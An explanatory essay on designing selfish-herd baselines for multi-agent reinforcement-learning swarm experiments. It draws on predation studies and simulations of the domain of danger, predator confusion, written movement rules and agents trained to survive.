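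Agents with limited domains can still harm one another. When an agent leaves a lone companion to join a larger cluster, the companion's domain doubles from 157 m² back to 314 m².

Limiting the domain also improves predictions about real predators. In *The measure of spatial position within groups that best predicts predation risk*, Lambert, Herbert-Read and Ioannou (2021) let sticklebacks attack groups of virtual prey. In stationary groups, the limited domain best predicted which prey the fish attacked, while Hamilton's unlimited domain predicted this poorly. In moving groups, the number of near neighbours was the best predictor, so a baseline for a moving swarm should not rely on domain area alone.

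### The confusion effect

The confusion effect, in which a predator loses track of its target among many similar ones, lowers s. *Oddity and the 'confusion effect' in predation* (Landeau and Terborgh, 1986) tested this with largemouth bass hunting silvery minnows. The bass caught lone minnows quickly. As schools grew, they made many failed attacks and took much longer to catch anything, and schools of eight or more effectively stopped them.

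Landeau and Terborgh then dyed one or two minnows blue. In a school of eight, this made the bass much better at catching both the blue minnows and the normal ones, but in a school of 15 the effect disappeared. An odd fish can thus endanger itself and its neighbours, which gives each fish a selfish reason to look like the rest. Each fish may have the same reason to move like the rest, so self-protection might explain even a swarm whose members all turn together.

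Jeschke and Tollrian (2007), in *Prey swarming*, combined their own experiments with earlier ones and found confusion in 16 of 25 pairings of predator and prey. Confusion can also lower f instead of s. Duffield and Ioannou (2017), in *Marginal predation*, projected moving dots onto a screen in a fish tank and found that sticklebacks were less likely to attack larger groups. In a simulation, confusion occurs only if the predator's programming or training produces it, for instance by causing the predator to keep switching targets. A baseline with a different predator would therefore give the wrong value of s.

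Brighton and colleagues separated the effect of fewer attacks from that of confusion using only counts. They watched Swainson's hawks hunt bats as these left a cave in New Mexico in a dense column, and compared lone bats with those in the column:

relative risk of capture = relative risk of attack × relative success of an attack.

Lone bats made up about 0.2% of the population but drew about 10% of the attacks, so a lone bat was more than 50 times as likely to be attacked as a bat in the column. If the column had confused the hawks, attacks on lone bats should have succeeded more often than attacks on the column. Instead, the hawks succeeded in 13% of attacks on lone bats and 31% of attacks on the column, although with only 23 attacks on lone bats the difference could be due to chance. The column protected its members because each one drew fewer attacks, and there was no sign of confusion.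 *Raptors avoid the confusion effect by targeting fixed points* proposes that hawks can avoid confusion by diving at a fixed point in the swarm instead of tracking one bat.

### Which place in the group is dangerous

The remaining factor, v, depends on where an agent is and how the predator hunts. Biologists call heavier losses at the edge of a group marginal predation. *Measuring marginal predation in animal groups* (Morrell and Hirsch, 2011) reports simulations in which predators that attacked from a distance took far more animals from the edge than from the centre, while those that attacked from close by took almost as many from the centre as from the edge.

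Bumann, Krause and Rubenstein (1997), in *Mortality risk of spatial positions in animal groups*, first reproduced Hamilton's stationary herd and then made the prey travel, with predators that either moved or lay in wait. Risk still rose from the centre to the edge, but it could also rise from the rear to the front, because the leading animals are the first to run into a predator. Their experiment with rock bass hunting chub confirmed that fish at the front were in more danger. The models also predicted that prey concerned only with their own risk would form a group that is longer than it is wide and more tightly packed at the front, which an observer might easily mistake for a sign of organised leadership.

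The pattern may reverse when prey can turn and flee. In *Injury-mediated decrease in locomotor performance increases predation risk in schooling fish*, Krause, Herbert-Read and colleagues (2017) filmed sailfish hunting sardines in the open ocean. The sailfish approached from the front about as often as from behind, but the sardines turned away and the sailfish chased them. As a result, all 34 captures that the researchers could place in the front or rear half of the school happened in the rear half.

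The centre of a group can be more dangerous than the edge. In *Both prey and predator features predict the individual predation risk*, Jolles, Sosna and colleagues (2022) tracked 125 attacks by pike on schools of 40 golden shiners. The pike approached so slowly that few shiners turned away, and in more than half the attacks the pike's head was inside the school when it struck. Fish near the centre were more than twice as likely to be targeted as those near the edge. Once the researchers accounted for position, fish with a smaller limited domain of danger were still at lower risk. Staying close to neighbours and moving to the centre are therefore different ways of seeking safety, and only the first worked against pike.

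A predator may also attack most often in one place and succeed most often in another. Science of Intelligence's *The shoal remembers* describes nearly 800 attacks by birds on shoals of sulphur mollies, small fish that respond to an attack by diving in waves. Attacks on the centre caught more fish but set off stronger waves, which forced the birds to wait longer before striking again. Kingfishers mostly attacked the edge, while great kiskadees, whose fast strikes often caught fish before the shoal could react, attacked the centre. A count of victims by position would mix the birds' choice of target with their chance of success, so attacks and catches need separate counts.

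### What to record in a simulation

Given the three factors, an experimenter should log attacks, successes per attack, the position of each victim and the total catch. In this invented example, 20 agents face the same predator for 1,000 periods, first scattered and then in a swarm. The experimenter replaces every agent that dies.

| | Scattered | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 400 | 200 |
| Catches | 200 | 40 |
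| Catches per attack | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Catches per agent per period | 0.010 | 0.002 |

Measured by total catch, the swarm is five times safer because the predator attacked half as often and each attack was 2.5 times less likely to succeed. Fewer encounters could explain the drop in attacks, and confusion could explain the lower success rate, but attacks could also fail because agents warned one another. The baseline therefore has to match each factor separately. If selfish agents facing the same predator also hold it to 0.20 catches per attack, warnings are not needed to explain the lower success rate. If they hold it only to 0.35, cooperation is one possible explanation for the remaining difference.

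The experimenter has to define an attack before comparing success rates. Brighton and colleagues counted a hawk's whole run at the bats as one attack, and a run at the column could include up to three grabs. If each grab succeeds 13% of the time, the rate against lone bats, then at least one of three grabs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.87³ = 0.34, close to the 31% they observed for the column. The column might look easier to attack only because the hawks got more tries.

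An agent's position should be logged at the moment the predator commits to a target. Logging it when the sailfish first approached would have made the front of the school look about as dangerous as the rear. The survivors' positions should be logged too, because smaller groups have a larger share of their members on the edge. When Morrell, Ruxton and James scattered 20 agents at random, a given agent started on the edge in 41% of runs, compared with 23% for 50 agents. So if 41% of the victims in a swarm of 20 come from the edge, the edge may be no more dangerous than the centre. To account for this, Duffield and Ioannou picked a random dot from the group at the moment of each real attack, repeated this 10,000 times, and compared the results with the sticklebacks' actual choices. They detected a preference for the edge only in groups of 16 or more.

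If dead agents stay dead, the total catch also needs adjusting. A swarm that loses half its members early has fewer left to lose, so later catches may fall even though each survivor is in as much danger as before. Dividing the catches in each period by the number of agents alive at the start of that period corrects for this.

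## Building the comparison agents

A baseline for a trained swarm is a second set of runs in which only the prey's policy changes. The arena, the predator, the speeds, the senses and the number of agents stay the same, because changing any of them could also make the swarms differ.

Selfish-herd simulations often treat animals as points, which can occupy the same spot. If the trained prey have bodies that cannot overlap, the comparison agents need the same bodies, or they will look more tightly packed for that reason alone. It also helps to start every kind of agent from the same positions. Morrell, Greenwood and Ruxton (2015), in *Consequences of variation in predator attack*, ran contests between movement rules with 1,000 replicates each, and reused one set of starting positions for prey and predators so that no rule could win because of luckier starting positions.

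If the predator learned alongside the prey, the experimenter should freeze its policy so that every group faces the same predator. But a predator that trained against a dense swarm may be bad at chasing scattered prey, which would make scattered comparison agents look safer than they are. Additional runs that retrain the predator against each kind of comparison agent would show how large this effect is.

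Prey can cluster for several reasons unrelated to cooperation, so one kind of comparison agent is not enough.

| Comparison agents | Reasons for closeness they include | What the experimenter can rule out as the whole explanation if the tested swarm is tighter |
|---|---|---|
| Random movers | Chance, walls and corners | Chance and the shape of the arena |
| Flee-only agents | Running from the same predator | Flight to the same places |
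| Agents following a written selfish-herd rule | Moving towards others for cover | That particular rule |
| Agents trained to shrink their own domain of danger | Any selfish positioning that training can find | Selfish geometry |
| Agents trained separately on survival | Any selfish benefit the arena offers | Self-interest, as far as separate training can find it |

### Random movers and flee-only agents

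Random movers turn at random, with the same speed and turning limits as the trained prey and in the same walled arena. They make a better comparison than dots placed at random because an arena can bunch agents by itself, for instance when they wander into a corner and are slow to leave. Their survival rate also serves as a minimum, since *Geometry for mutualistic and selfish herds* found that moving at random brought simulated animals no benefit and could even harm them.

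The simplest flee-only agent heads straight away from the nearest predator at full speed. In a walled arena, it soon gets stuck against a wall, where a trained agent might have learned to double back. A fairer version learns from the same survival-only reward as the tested prey, but the experimenter blanks out all its inputs about other prey. The experimenter can then measure how close together prey end up from fleeing alone.

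### Four written rules

Under a selfish-herd rule, an agent recalculates its direction of movement from its neighbours' positions at every time step.

Under Hamilton's nearest-neighbour rule, the agent heads for whichever neighbour is closest. A second rule sends it to the neighbour it can reach soonest, which may be a different one if the agent has to turn round first. *Geometry for mutualistic and selfish herds* found that this rule beats Hamilton's, and Morrell and colleagues cite an experiment in which sticklebacks seemed to follow it. Under an averaging rule, the agent heads for the mean position of its three nearest neighbours, or some other fixed number. The local crowding rule takes in up to 20 neighbours and gives one at a distance of x metres the weight

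f(x) = 1 / (1 + 0.375x),

so near neighbours count for more, but a distant crowd can outweigh them.

The rules can send the same agent in different directions. Suppose an agent on a line faces east, with neighbours 1 m and 3 m to the west, and one neighbour 1.2 m and a crowd of six 5 m to the east. It moves at 0.15 m per second, roughly a stickleback's speed, and needs 2 seconds to turn round.

| Rule | Calculation | Direction |
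|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 m west, 1.2 m east | West |
| Neighbour reached soonest | 8.7 s west including the turn, 8.0 s east | East |
| Average of three neighbours | (−3 − 1 + 1.2) / 3 = −0.9 m | West |
| Average of seven neighbours | (−3 − 1 + 1.2 + 4 × 5) / 7 = 2.5 m | East |
| Local crowding | Total weight 1.2 west, 2.8 east | East |

### The dilemma of the selfish herd

Hamilton's rule, under which each agent walks towards its nearest neighbour, produces small clumps instead of one herd. Suppose six agents stand on a line at 0, 2, 7, 9, 15 and 16 m. The agents at 0 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbours, so they walk towards each other and meet at 1. The other four pair up in the same way at 8 and 15.5. Every agent now has its nearest neighbour right beside it, so under the rule none of them moves again.

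Agents on a plane form clumps in much the same way. If we go from any agent to its nearest neighbour, then to that agent's nearest neighbour, and so on, the distances can only shrink, so the chain must end with two agents that are each other's nearest neighbours. Each such pair becomes the core of a clump. When points lie at random on a large plane, about 62% of them belong to such a pair, so twenty agents would form roughly six clumps of about three.

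*The dilemma of the selfish herd* (Viscido, Miller and Wethey, 2002) named the problem that rules easy for animals to follow fail to produce true aggregations. *Simulated evolution of selfish herd behavior* also notes that realistic herds appear to need rules that use more than the nearest neighbours. An experimenter who compared a trained swarm only with nearest-neighbour agents might find that the swarm formed one herd while the agents formed six clumps, and attribute the difference to cooperation. But a crowding rule that is just as selfish could also have produced one herd.

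*The Role of Neighbours Selection on Cohesion and Order of Swarms* (Calvão and Brigatti, 2014) presents a rule that is nearly as simple as Hamilton's and can keep a swarm together. Each agent looks in a random direction, picks the nearest neighbour within a limited angle of view, and moves until it is a fixed distance from that neighbour. If the view covers the full circle, this is Hamilton's rule and the swarm breaks up, but if the view is narrow enough, the agents form one compact herd and their average domain of danger shrinks by up to 75%. The narrow view probably helps because an agent at the edge of a clump sometimes looks outwards, sees none of its companions, and moves towards the next clump.

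### Which rule to choose

The best rule depends partly on how soon the predator strikes after the prey start to move. In *The Temporal Selfish Herd*, Morrell and colleagues mixed equal numbers of agents following three of the rules, at four agents per square metre, and measured each agent's share of the total domain area. During the first second, nearest-neighbour agents and those averaging over three neighbours did equally well, and crowding agents did worse. Averaging over three neighbours was best from one to five seconds, and crowding was best after that. An agent heading for a distant crowd can spend several seconds alone with a large domain, while one heading for its nearest neighbour soon reaches another agent.

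These times depend on the scale of the model. At that density, an agent's nearest neighbour is typically about 25 cm away, and an agent covers 15 cm in one second and 75 cm in five. As a rough guide for other arenas, crowding is the best selfish choice if prey can cover at least three times the typical nearest-neighbour distance before the attack, and a simpler rule is better otherwise. Morrell and James also found that complex rules did best in small, compact populations and simple rules did best in large, sparse ones.

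The best movement rule also depends on where the predator attacks from. In *Spatial positioning in the selfish herd*, Morrell and colleagues put one agent with a different rule into each group. A nearest-neighbour agent ended up on the edge more often than chance would predict, while a crowding agent was the best at reaching the centre. That favours crowding when predators strike from outside. The 2015 contests started with equal numbers of agents using crowding and averaging over seven neighbours. Crowding usually took over when the predator came from outside, but averaging did better when the predator appeared inside the group.

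Those contests also suggest that selfish agents may not arrive at the best rule. In each generation the predator ate one agent, and the more survivors followed a rule, the more likely the replacement was to follow it. Morrell and colleagues found that a single agent with a more complex rule often failed to take over a group with a simpler one, even when the complex rule would have persisted once it was common. Running several written rules is therefore safer than picking the one that performs best.

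None of the four rules uses the predator's position, although many trained prey can see the predator. *Do "selfish-herd" mechanics select for coordinated collective motion?* (Sankey, 2023) reports that simulated animals that tried to crowd into the centre were more likely to be caught, because they ended up at the back of a fleeing herd. A crowding rule may therefore not serve an agent's own interest during a chase. An experimenter can combine the rule with fleeing by adding a pull towards neighbours to a push away from the predator. The combined rule belongs in the baseline only if agents using it are caught less often than flee-only agents in the same group.

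### Agents that learn to be selfish

Hand-written rules restrict the baseline to strategies that somebody has thought of. Training agents to shrink their own domains of danger, as the Konstanz group did, removes that restriction. The agents should be trained to minimize the area of their limited domain of danger.

A reward of −Aₜ at every step, where Aₜ is the area of the agent's domain of danger at step t, penalises a large domain for as long as the agent has one. Rewarding each reduction in area, Aₜ₋₁ − Aₜ, does not do this. Without discounting, those rewards add up to A₀ − A_T, where T is the last step, so only the first and last areas count and an agent loses nothing by spending most of the run in danger. The experimenter can calculate the area from every agent's exact position, since it is used only in the reward, but the policy must receive the same inputs as the tested prey.

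This reward covers only geometry, so it leaves out the confusion effect and any advantage in following a neighbour that has spotted the predator. Agents trained separately on survival can learn to use both if they get enough extra training to make up for not sharing experience. If a swarm trained with a team reward is no tighter, no safer and no more responsive to neighbours than these agents, those measures give no reason to suspect cooperation.

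If the swarm being tested already consists of separately trained survivors, this comparison would compare it with itself. The other comparison agents are still useful for finding out which selfish benefit keeps the swarm together.

### Why Boids cannot be the baseline

A comparison flock built with Boids, a program that Craig Reynolds published in 1987 for computer animation, cannot show what self-interest would produce. Each simulated bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, matches the speed and heading of those nearby, and steers towards their average position. The result looks like a real flock, but Reynolds wrote attraction and alignment into the program, so the birds flock even when there is no predator and no risk to reduce.

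The nearest-neighbour rule also has attraction built in, which is the main weakness of all the written rules. Reynolds chose his rules to make the motion look natural, but using written rules is justified because an experimenter can check whether following one lowers an agent's own risk. Agents trained to survive or to reduce their own domain of danger avoid the problem, because nobody tells them to approach one another.

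Boids can still help check the measurements. If a measure of alignment does not detect alignment in a Boids flock, where it is certain to be present, there is no point in applying the measure to a trained swarm.

### How the choice goes wrong

A baseline can be too weak. Kimbell and Morrell (2015), in *'Selfish herds' of guppies follow complex movement rules*, passed a model bird over 12 shoals of ten guppies, once in clear water and once in murky water. They compared the direction each fish took with the directions predicted by five rules. If the fish had moved at random, the predictions would have been off by 90° on average.

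| Rule | Average error in clear water | Average error in murky water |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the predator | 74° | 93° |
| Nearest neighbour | 75° | 82° |
| Average of two neighbours | 62° | 76° |
| Centre of the group | 48° | 74° |
| Local crowding | 50° | 72° |

In clear water, all five rules predicted the guppies' movements better than random movement did. Someone who had tested only the nearest-neighbour rule might have concluded that guppies follow it, although two other rules were much better predictors. Random placement is an equally weak baseline for a trained swarm.

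The murky-water trials illustrate a different mistake, giving the baseline agents information that the tested agents lack. The guppies could see only about 10 cm in a tank 50 cm wide. The more complex rules predicted their paths less well than in clear water, and their shoals were more fragmented. The fish that gathered started just as quickly as in clear water, which is evidence against their feeling safer when they could see less, a possibility Kimbell and Morrell considered. Simulated fish with a view of the whole tank would probably have formed a tighter shoal than the real ones could. Cooperation in a trained swarm may go unnoticed if the baseline agents have this advantage, and ordinary selfish behaviour may be mistaken for cooperation if they sense less than the trained prey.

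An experimenter can also adjust a baseline until it matches the data. Calvão and Brigatti could turn a single compact herd into isolated clumps by changing one angle. They chose a narrow angle and obtained groups that resembled those of real crabs, which is a fair way to show that a simple rule can produce such groups. But a baseline with an adjustable angle might match a cooperative swarm as easily as a selfish one. The settings should come from the system under test. For instance, the number of neighbours can be based on the prey's senses, and the size of the limited domain on the predator's reach. If a setting still has to be fitted, the experimenter can fit it on runs with one predator and test it on runs with another.

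### Checklist

- **Fix the statistics in advance.** Before looking at the trained swarm, write down what to measure, such as spacing, number of separate groups and catches per attack, and how large a difference would matter. Correct for the number of tests. Morrell and colleagues ran 180 and tightened their threshold to allow for it. At the usual 5% threshold, about nine of 180 tests would look significant by chance.
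- **Train from many random seeds.** A seed is the number that determines a network's starting values and the chance events in training. *Evolving the selfish herd* found that the same conditions could produce two distinct types of group, both stable. If one training run in five ends in the rarer type, five seeds will miss it about a third of the time, and 20 seeds about 1% of the time.
- **Count training runs, not episodes.** A thousand episodes with one trained network are still evidence about only one network.
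- **Use several types of predator.** Include fast and slow attacks, and attacks from outside and inside the group.
- **Compare the inputs.** List what each kind of agent senses, and at what range, next to the same list for the tested prey.
- **Report every comparison.** Include the baselines that match the swarm as well as those that differ from it.
- **Save every agent's full track.** The shuffle test, which recombines separate runs to look for coordination, needs them.

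## What purely selfish agents already produce

Hamilton's frogs jump into a heap and stay there. Simulated agents with purely selfish aims also circle, travel together and spread danger evenly among themselves, so self-interest can explain a swarm that does these things.

### A herd that keeps turning

*Dynamics and risk sharing in groups of selfish individuals* (Monter, Heuthe and colleagues, 2023) gives the full account of the Konstanz experiment, in which 100 agents learned to shrink their own domains of danger. Each agent was a disc of diameter σ that could see only what was in front of it. It received five numbers, one for each 36° slice of its view, and each number was higher when the slice contained more neighbours or closer ones. At every step the agent went straight, curved left, curved right or stood still. The simulation contained no predator, so the area of an agent's domain was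 used as the measure of its risk.

The reward at each step was

r = (A_max − A) / (A_max − A_min) − c [1 − tanh((d − d₀)/2)].

A is the area of the agent's limited domain of danger, which extends at most 10σ from the agent. A_max is the area of a full circle of that radius, about 314σ², and A_min is the area of the agent's own body. The first term is 0 for an agent with no neighbour near enough to shrink its domain, and 1 for an agent with the smallest possible domain. The second term penalises near-collisions, based on the distance d to the nearest neighbour in body diameters. Because tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, the penalty equals c when d = d₀ and fades as the neighbour moves away. Monter and colleagues set c to 0.375 and compared d₀ = 1 with d₀ = 1.5. Neither term depends on another agent's reward.

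After about 30 training episodes, or nine million individual actions, agents that started in random positions gathered into a cohesive herd and kept moving. With d₀ = 1, the herd turned around a single centre, while with d₀ = 1.5, several small, shifting whirls formed.

To measure rotation, we can score each agent +1 if it faces exactly anticlockwise around the herd's centre, −1 if it faces exactly clockwise, and 0 if it faces straight in or out. The absolute value of the average score was about 0.6 for the herd with one whirl and 0.1 for the herd with several. Anyone who reuses this measure should average before dropping the signs, because otherwise agents facing in random directions would score 2/π, or about 0.64. The formula that Monter and colleagues print drops the signs first, but their score of 0.1 suggests that they averaged first, and their plots of the agents' paths show the orbits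 directly.

### Why the herd does not freeze

The reward favours small domains, so the agents' clustering is unsurprising. Their motion is more informative, because earlier selfish herds packed together and stopped. According to Monter and colleagues, the herd keeps moving because agents at the edge gain by pushing inwards, while the penalty keeps the herd from packing tightly. In two other models, the need for space also seems to keep a herd moving.

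Zhou and colleagues had each agent look for a position whose domain was as close as possible in size to a target area. When the target was small, the agents formed a tight clump and stopped, because every better position was inside the clump and blocked by other agents. When the target was more than roughly a hundred times the area a tightly packed agent takes up, the herd loosened, kept moving and began to rotate. With still larger targets, the agents mostly moved straight towards or away from the centre. An agent that aims for a large domain is no longer minimising its risk, so the target represents a compromise between safety and space.

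In *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together*, Brambati, Celani and colleagues (2025) let each agent choose how far to turn towards its neighbours' average heading and how far towards their average position. They penalised agents for being too far from their neighbours or too close to them. Groups of 100 learned to travel together with an alignment score of about 0.95, where 1 means that all agents face the same way. Basing the penalty on domain area instead of distance made no qualitative difference. But without the penalty for crowding, agents learned to head for their neighbours' average position and formed a compact swarm with no common direction.

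The experiment by Brambati and colleagues shows that selfish agents can have their own reasons to choose alignment, but not that they would invent it, since the agents were given alignment as an option. Groups of 100 reached the same alignment when every agent learned separately, so policy sharing is not necessary for this result. In groups of 1,600, separate learners reached an alignment of 0.84, compared with 0.94 for agents that shared their training, because some had not learned a good policy in the time available.

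### Equal risk without turn-taking

Agents in Monter and colleagues' herd continually moved between the centre and the edge. Over short periods some were much more exposed than others, but after about 500 steps their average domain areas were almost identical. An observer might conclude that they were taking turns at the dangerous edge.

Taking turns would require agents to respond to how long each of them had been exposed. These agents could not, because their policy's only inputs were the five current crowding numbers, which did not record the past or distinguish one neighbour from another. Agents left the centre because they could not control what their neighbours did. According to the University of Konstanz summary, others kept pushing towards the same places.

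Equal exposure is also less surprising because all 100 agents had the same policy and the same body, so they differed only in position. Once every agent has passed through every part of the herd many times, their average exposures have to converge. The main finding is that the agents mix. In a frozen clump, the same agents would always be on the edge, so even identical agents would face permanently unequal risks.

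Some herds mix more slowly than others. An agent's exposure stayed correlated with its earlier exposure for about 100 steps in the strongly rotating herd and about 1,000 in the weakly rotating one. Someone who watched the weakly rotating herd for only 100 steps might wrongly conclude that some agents had permanently safer places.

A population with several policies would be a harder test. Monter and colleagues still found equal exposure when they changed the angle of vision, increased the noise in the agents' movements and stopped neighbours from blocking the view, but these changes applied to every agent. Brambati and colleagues leave mixed populations to future work. If one policy were better at reaching the centre, mixing would even out exposure among agents that shared a policy, but a gap between policies would remain.

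Other evidence suggests that such gaps would be common. The lone nearest-neighbour agents in Morrell, Ruxton and James's simulations tended to end up on the edge. *Consistent Individual Differences Drive Collective Behavior and Group Functioning of Schooling Fish* reports that less sociable fish, which were also faster, tended to swim at the edge and front. This pattern grew stronger over time, whereas mixing would have weakened it. In the primate simulations of *Better Safe than Sorry*, a difference in fleeing, avoidance or speed was enough on its own to separate a group into a centre and an edge. Even in starling flocks, birds at the border keep their positions longer than birds inside, according to *Diffusion of individual birds in starling flocks* (2012).

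An experimenter could test whether equal exposure depends on the agents being alike by training several herds from different random seeds and combining agents from each into one herd. Each policy was trained only among copies of itself, so the agents may need some further training together, with separate networks. The experimenter would then measure exposure by averaging each agent's domain area over several thousand steps. If exposure is equal within each policy but differs between policies, the original equality depended on the agents being alike. If it is equal across clearly different policies, mixing within the herd is strong enough to cancel their differences. Selfish agents could produce either result, so equal exposure would still not be evidence of turn-taking.

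### When bodies block the way

In *Collective Motion as an Ultimate Effect in Crowded Selfish Herds*, Yang and Schmickl (2019) used simulated evolution instead of reinforcement learning, and each agent had its own small network. They placed 200 agents on a grid of 120 by 120 cells whose opposite edges were joined. Each cell could hold only one agent, so agents could move north, south, east or west only if the next cell was empty. After 2,000 time steps, the simulation removed the ten agents that had averaged the fewest neighbours in the eight surrounding cells and replaced them with offspring of randomly chosen survivors. They repeated this for 3,000 generations in each of 500 runs, and nearly all the runs passed through the same three stages.

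| Generation | Strategy | When agents tend to leave a cell | Resulting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Coward | Rarely, if they have any neighbour | Many small groups |
| 200 | Explorer | When they have fewer than 4 neighbours | A few large, stationary herds |
| 1,000 | Dodger | Even with 3, 4 or sometimes 5 neighbours | Long, drifting herds |

The coward strategy spread because solitary agents had the fewest neighbours and died first. Once almost every agent had company, those in pairs and small groups became the most exposed, and selection favoured explorers, which abandoned small groups to look for larger ones. In the large herds that formed, agents in the middle had seven or eight neighbours, but those on the edge had fewer and could not get in because other agents' bodies blocked them. Dodgers slid along the edge, which exposed the agents behind them. Those agents then had a reason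 to move too, and the protected interior disappeared.

Because every agent tried to avoid the worst position, all of them ended up with less cover than even the most exposed explorers had had. The average number of neighbours fell to about two, compared with about three for those explorers. An observer who saw only the final herd, drifting along with its members about equally exposed, might easily think the arrangement benefited the group.

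The simulation probably helped dodgers to spread by removing ten agents per generation, however well covered they were. An agent could therefore survive by exposing others as well as by covering itself, and total deaths did not rise when the herd lost its interior. If a predator caught more prey in loose herds, dodging would be more dangerous and might not spread.

Yang and Schmickl also let agents on the edge move inwards by swapping places with a neighbour. Without swapping, moving herds always evolved. When attempted swaps succeeded with a probability of 0.5 or more, stationary herds always evolved, in which agents mostly had four or five neighbours. At lower probabilities above zero, either kind of herd could evolve. Once agents on the edge could get inside, they no longer needed to keep leaving their places, and the explorer strategy remained stable.

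Giving the selfish comparison agents the same solid bodies as the tested prey therefore matters for movement as well as spacing. If the selfish agents could pass through one another but the tested prey could not, the selfish herd might stand still while the tested herd drifted, and an experimenter could mistake an effect of crowding for cooperation.

Each agent had its own network, so the drifting did not depend on a shared policy. Yang and Schmickl also scattered the agents at random at the start of every generation to avoid the effects of kin selection. But the networks within a population became very similar, which may again partly explain why exposure was roughly equal in the final herd.

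### Swarms that confuse a predator

Neither of those simulations contained a predator that could fail. Olson, Hintze and colleagues (2012), in *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior*, added one and made its success depend on how many prey it could see around its target:

chance of capture = 1 / n,

where n is the number of visible prey within 30 virtual metres of the target, including the target itself. An attack on a lone prey always succeeded, while an attack on one of five prey close together succeeded 20% of the time. If each of the five was equally likely to be the target, its risk per attack was 0.2 × 1/5, or 4%. Staying together would therefore have paid unless the group drew at least 25 times as many attacks as a lone prey. The predator also had to wait ten steps after every attempt, so failures cost it time.

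Each trial pitted 50 prey against one predator that moved three times as fast as they did. Olson and colleagues let both sides evolve for 1,200 generations and ran the experiment 180 times with predator confusion and 180 times without it.

| After 1,200 generations | With confusion | Without confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of prey within 30 m of one another | 12.5 | 0.7 |
| Average distance to the nearest prey (m) | 22.5 | 46.7 |
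| Prey still alive at the end, out of 50 | 34.7 | 25.5 |

Cohesive swarms evolved in 70% of the runs with predator confusion. They never evolved in the runs without it, and the prey in those runs spread out as far as they could. The predators attacked swarms more often than scattered prey, but so many attacks failed that more prey survived. When Olson and colleagues narrowed the predator's field of view to 60°, so that it rarely saw several prey at once, swarming disappeared.

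These prey were not selfish, though, because all 50 in a trial were clones and selection scored their shared genome by how many of them stayed alive. Olson and colleagues used clones to exclude the selfish-herd effect. The experiment shows that predator confusion can make swarming benefit a group, but it doesn't show whether prey would swarm if selection scored each one on its own survival.

In a companion study, *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack*, Olson, Knoester and Adami (2013) gave each of 100 prey its own genome and scored it only on how long it survived. The capture formula was almost the same, but it counted every prey near the target, including those the predator could not see. Prey evolved into swarms with an average density of 26.2 by the same measure, compared with 3.9 when nearby prey did not affect the predator's success. In longer runs without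 that effect, the prey were still scattered after 10,000 generations. Swarming evolved only when the predators were faster than the prey, since prey that could outrun them did not need to swarm.

Olson and colleagues note that their formula can also represent group defence. In the simulation, however, a prey's presence protected its neighbours automatically, so this benefit was a by-product.

Selfish prey also formed swarms when every attack succeeded, but the result depended on where the predator struck. An artificial predator removed one of 250 prey every four steps. Cohesive swarms evolved in fewer than 1,000 generations when the predator always attacked from outside the group, but took more than 5,000 when it struck the prey nearest a random point, as Hamilton's lion does. Adding frequent attacks that wiped out the densest part of the group prevented swarming. A very dense swarm may therefore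 indicate only that the predator attacks from outside the group.

The prey in these swarms followed simple rules. Most of those that evolved under attacks from outside used a single forward-facing sensor. An agent turned until it detected another prey, then moved towards it. In the experiment with clones, the prey ignored the predator and reacted only to one another. They were coordinated in the limited sense that each one's actions depended on its neighbours' actions. Prey scored on their own survival also followed others in this way, so following does not require cooperation.

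Real predators can reduce the protection that confusion gives. Cooper and Herbert-Read describe sparrowhawks that attacked redshank flocks repeatedly, which made the flocks smaller and raised the hawks' predicted success by as much as 1.6 times. In Olson and colleagues' simulations, the predators evolved and could learn to pick off prey at the edge, but the formula for capture stayed fixed.

### Signs that cannot by themselves rule out a selfish herd

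- Density: selfish prey can form very tight groups, especially when predators attack from outside or have trouble catching prey that stay close together.
- Rotation: a herd can turn because its members want small domains but also need space. Comparison agents therefore need the same penalty for collisions as the tested swarm.
- Shared movement: agents may travel together because they follow a neighbour for safety, avoid collisions or keep leaving the edge.
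- Equal risk: agents that follow the same policy will have equal average exposure if they mix for long enough. Evidence of turn-taking would have to show that agents give up safe places more readily to those that have been exposed for longer.

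## Comparing agents trained only to survive with the baseline

In the two main experiments with a survival-only reward, the prey ended up in groups, as Monter and colleagues' agents did. But neither experiment included enough comparison agents to show whether the prey grouped because they sought cover or because they fled to the same places.

### A predator that picks at random

Hahn and colleagues trained their policies with ten fish in a 40 by 40 arena whose edges wrap around. The fish swim at a constant speed, pass through one another and control only how they turn. The predator heads for the nearest fish, but if several are within a set distance, it picks one of them at random and follows it for a while before choosing again. Having four others in range therefore reduces a fish's chance of being picked from 100% to 20%. This dilution effect is built into the predator's rule, and a fish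 can exploit it by staying near others.

The predator normally moves no faster than the fish and could never catch one that swam away, so Hahn and colleagues gave it occasional bursts of speed.

The researchers compared the trained fish with two hand-written kinds. TurnAway fish are flee-only agents that head directly away from the predator and ignore the other fish. Boids fish follow Reynolds's three flocking rules plus a push away from the predator, with the strength of each rule chosen for long survival. A program then grouped densely packed fish and left the rest unassigned. With 40 fish in the arena, many TurnAway fish remained unassigned, but the trained fish formed about as many groups as the Boids did, and of about the same size. Fleeing a moving predator does not by itself produce that much grouping, so the trained fish were probably also responding to one another.

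The average distance between fish within a group was similar for all the policies. This is weak evidence because the program picked out groups for being dense.

To test whether their trained fish were only fleeing in the same direction, Hahn and colleagues pinned the predator to one spot. They could not remove it because the network needs its position as an input. The fish still gathered, as far from the predator as possible, and circled there. Hahn and colleagues took this as evidence against mere flight, but the shape of the arena undermines that argument. On a wrapped 40 by 40 square, exactly one point is farthest from a fixed predator, 20 across and 20 up, or about 28 away. Nearly every fish that keeps turning away from the predator will end up at that point and, since no fish can stop, keep moving around it, so ten fish that could not see one another would look much the same. Pinning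 the predator for the TurnAway fish too would have shown how much of the gathering depended on neighbours.

### Why fleeing did better

Individual TurnAway fish survived longer than the trained ones, and the predator caught fewer fish per step overall. Swarming was therefore not the best available arrangement for the group, so there is no group benefit here for cooperation to explain.

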